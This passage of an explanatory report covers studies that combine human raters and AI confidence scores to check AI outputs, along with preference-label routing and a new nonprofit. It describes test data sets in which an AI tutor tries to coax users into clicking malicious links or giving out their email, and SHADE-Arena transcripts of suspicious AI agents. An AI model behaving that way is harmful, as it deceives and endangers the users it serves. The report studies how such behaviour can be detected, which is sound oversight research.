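
The waves drew on the same pool but not always the same raters, so some of the improvement could come from weaker raters leaving. Some raters had also practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks. The size of the improvement is uncertain too, because the study's main text puts the first-wave majority at 80.6% and an appendix puts it at 84.7%. The third-wave majority scored 85.8%, so by the appendix figure majorities hardly improved, though individual raters clearly did.

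Offering raters money for accuracy had a similar but weaker effect. In another test, raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus raised the accuracy of raters who worked unaided from 61% to 67% on the sentences the AI had got wrong. With the bonus, raters who saw evidence were only 3.5 points more accurate than those who worked unaided, a difference that could be due to chance. The bonus did not reduce over-reliance among raters who saw the reasons and verdict.

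A display that helps raters at first may therefore stop helping them. An organisation could detect this by keeping a small group of raters unaided and comparing them with the aided raters every few months. Every display in the DeepMind experiments slowed raters down, so the comparison would also show whether the help is worth the extra time.

### The same method on a wider range of tasks

In May 2026, a team that Jain also led reported a much smaller gain. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* used 1,886 items from nine data sets, including graduate-level science questions, reading comprehension on long stories, and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which answered every item 20 times and stated its confidence each time. About 420 people recruited through Prolific answered the same items unaided.

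The researchers used 40% of the items to adjust the confidence scores and choose thresholds, and measured accuracy on the rest. This is a fairer test than the DeepMind study's. They left out one data set on which GPT-5-mini was almost always right. On the remaining 952 test items, GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% and the majority vote of the human reviewers scored 49.9%. The best combination of the two scored 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or about four items, better than GPT-5-mini alone.

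A gain that small is not distinguishable from zero. The researchers had planned the study to detect an effect as large as DeepMind's, and they estimate that it had only a 5.4% chance of detecting one as small as they found. DeepMind's gain of 1.6 points also has a wide margin of error, so some of the difference between the two studies may be due to chance.

But a larger gain was possible. People were right and GPT-5-mini was wrong on 8.9% of the items, so a router that always picked whichever was right would have scored about 78%. The actual routers achieved less than a twentieth of the possible improvement.

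#### How well confidence predicts error

Routing cases to fact-checkers by the AI's confidence works only if the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones, and good calibration doesn't guarantee this. An AI that is right on 80% of items and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to choose which items a person should check.

AUROC measures how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. On 191 items drawn from across the data sets, the best of the 39 scoring methods tested reached 0.81. On the three data sets about deception, every method came out close to 0.5. Recalibrating the scores can't fix this, because they contain almost no information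 about which answers are right.

The deception tasks were also where people could help most. In one data set, an AI tutor sometimes tries to get the user to do something unsafe. People noticed when the tutor was coaxing out someone's email address, while GPT-5-mini was better at spotting suspicious links. The human majority answer was right on 83.3% of these conversations, compared with 81.7% for GPT-5-mini, but the model's confidence was no help in choosing which conversations to send to people.

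In SHADE-Arena, another of these data sets, people and GPT-5-mini judged whether an AI agent's behaviour was suspicious, so whenever they disagreed, one of them was right. They disagreed on about 60% of the transcripts. A perfect router would have scored around 80%, against 58% for GPT-5-mini. However, people were right on only 42% of the transcripts, and about two-thirds of the transcripts were deceptive, so answering "suspicious" every time would have beaten both people and GPT-5-mini. Many of the cases in which only the people were right may therefore have been lucky guesses, which no routing method can predict, so the 80% somewhat overstates what routing could achieve. The same applies, to a lesser extent, to the 8.9% overall.

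#### Hard for the AI and hard for people

Even where confidence did predict errors, people often couldn't correct them. On the 122 test items with the lowest confidence in their data sets, GPT-5-mini was right only 37.7% of the time, so the scores had picked out difficult items. But the majority answer from people was right only 35.2% of the time. By the formula for the gain, sending all of these items to people would have made the combined system slightly worse.

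This is the clearest difference from the DeepMind study, in which people kept most of their accuracy on the sentences where the AI's confidence was low. Anyone with a search engine and some patience can check most factual sentences, but a layperson who can't answer a graduate chemistry question still can't answer it when the AI fails too. Specialists might have produced a very different result. The AI's overall lead was also larger, at 19 points compared with seven over the fact-checking majority.

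#### Showing people two answers, or part of the problem

The May 2026 study also tested two kinds of help on the low-confidence items. In the first, people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above GPT-5-mini's own 37.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement came from items that GPT-5-mini had answered correctly. People adopted one of the two suggested answers 77% of the time when GPT-5-mini's main answer was right and 61% of the time when that answer was wrong.

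People who adopt the AI's correct answers avoid making routed items worse, but the combined system can only beat the AI if people are right where the AI is wrong. The suggestions didn't clearly improve people's accuracy on those items, and the combined system again scored 69.3%.

Recchia and colleagues suspect that something similar explains the results of a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could chat with a language model beat both the model alone and unaided people. They reanalysed the transcripts and found that people did best on factual questions when they asked the model least. Participants may have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. This is also routing, but based on the person's confidence instead of the AI's. It stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

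For the second kind of help, GPT-5-mini split each item into smaller questions, nine on average. It answered the ones it was confident about, passed the rest to people, and then combined all the answers. This worked for questions that require several separate facts, raising accuracy on one set of them from 45% to 55%. It failed on all 17 deception items. In one, a tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link, and GPT-5-mini turned the conversation into ten questions about gardening, the tutor's supposed subject. Nobody was asked whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, and passing questions to people can't help when the right question isn't among them.

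### Learning which preference pairs need a person

Routing can also use criteria other than the AI's confidence. For preference labels, researchers have trained models to find the pairs of answers that are worth paying a human to label.

In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda and colleagues looked for the best mixture of human and AI labels. They collected about 10,000 pairs that had both kinds of label, trained reward models on different mixtures, and measured each model's performance. They used the results to train a second model that predicts how well a new mixture will perform, and a router used its predictions to decide which pairs should go to people. Reward models trained on the chosen mixtures outperformed those trained on only human or only AI labels. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns.

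This method chooses pairs for human labeling based on how much the human label would affect the final result, so it can work even where the AI's confidence is uninformative. However, it needs thousands of pairs labeled by both humans and the AI before it can save any human work.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, start with AI labels alone and look for the ones that don't fit. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. For each pair, the researchers then calculate

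gap = score of the answer GPT-4o preferred − score of the other answer

Suppose GPT-4o labels the factually correct answer as better in 90 of 100 pairs and a polite but mistaken one as better in the other ten. The reward model will mostly learn to score correct answers higher. It will therefore tend to contradict its training labels on the ten exceptions, which makes the gap negative for those pairs.

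The researchers rank all the pairs by this gap and treat them differently according to their position:

1. Where the gap is large and positive, they keep GPT-4o's label.
2. Where it is strongly negative, they reverse the label without asking anyone.
3. People label pairs from the next part of the ranking, where the gap is less negative or close to zero.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times to give it more weight, together with the AI labels that look safe.

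They repeat this for several rounds. On chatbot replies, GPT-4o's agreement with human labels was 74.7%, and the reward model reached 89.6% using human labels for 6% of the pairs. On summaries, agreement rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%. Using the same number of human labels on random pairs produced about a sixteenth of the improvement on replies and a fifth on summaries.

Chatbots trained on the resulting labels also did slightly better than those trained only on human labels. They beat the starting model 58.1% of the time on replies, compared with 55.7% for those trained only on human labels. On summaries, the figures were 62.3% and 60.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged these comparisons, so the results show what an AI judge prefers.

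The agreement figures are surprisingly high. Lee and colleagues used an estimate that people comparing summaries agree only 73–77% of the time, and a model can't match individual votes 88% of the time when people disagree that often. The human labels in this test must therefore have been unusually consistent, and the gains would probably be smaller on ordinary preference data.

The ranking also reveals only errors that are inconsistent with the rest of GPT-4o's labels. A consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers, would give the affected pairs large positive gaps. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people check a sample from the top of the ranking, less than 0.1% of the data. In a set of 100,000 pairs, that is fewer than 100 labels, which is enough to show that GPT-4o is labeling by seriously wrong criteria but not to detect a modest bias.

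### Sampura Research

In 2026 Jain left DeepMind to start a nonprofit, Sampura Research, with Joshua Jacob, another former Google employee. It will continue this work, and the funder Coefficient Giving has provided or pledged about $11 million. They plan to spend the first six months building better judges, meaning people, AI systems or combinations of the two that assess whether an AI has behaved correctly in a conversation or a longer task. A leaderboard will compare the combinations with AI judges and human reviewers working alone. After that, they want AI companies to use the best judges to train, test and monitor their models.

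A related project began in spring 2026 under SPAR, the research programme that supported the study of nine data sets. According to Manifund's *Human-AI Complementarity for Identifying Harm*, the project aimed to collect tasks on which people and AI each score below 70% alone, and to improve the methods for measuring confidence, routing items and splitting them into parts. Harder tasks leave more errors to correct, but judging by the low-confidence items in the earlier study, people may not be able to correct them.

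Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, doubts that a general benchmark means much unless it is tied to specific uses. The results so far partly support her objection, because routing helped with checking factual sentences but barely helped across a mixture of tasks. A leaderboard that reports each task separately would address some of her concern. Jain and Jacob accept that AI may be the best judge of AI, but they don't want to assume so before testing what people can add.
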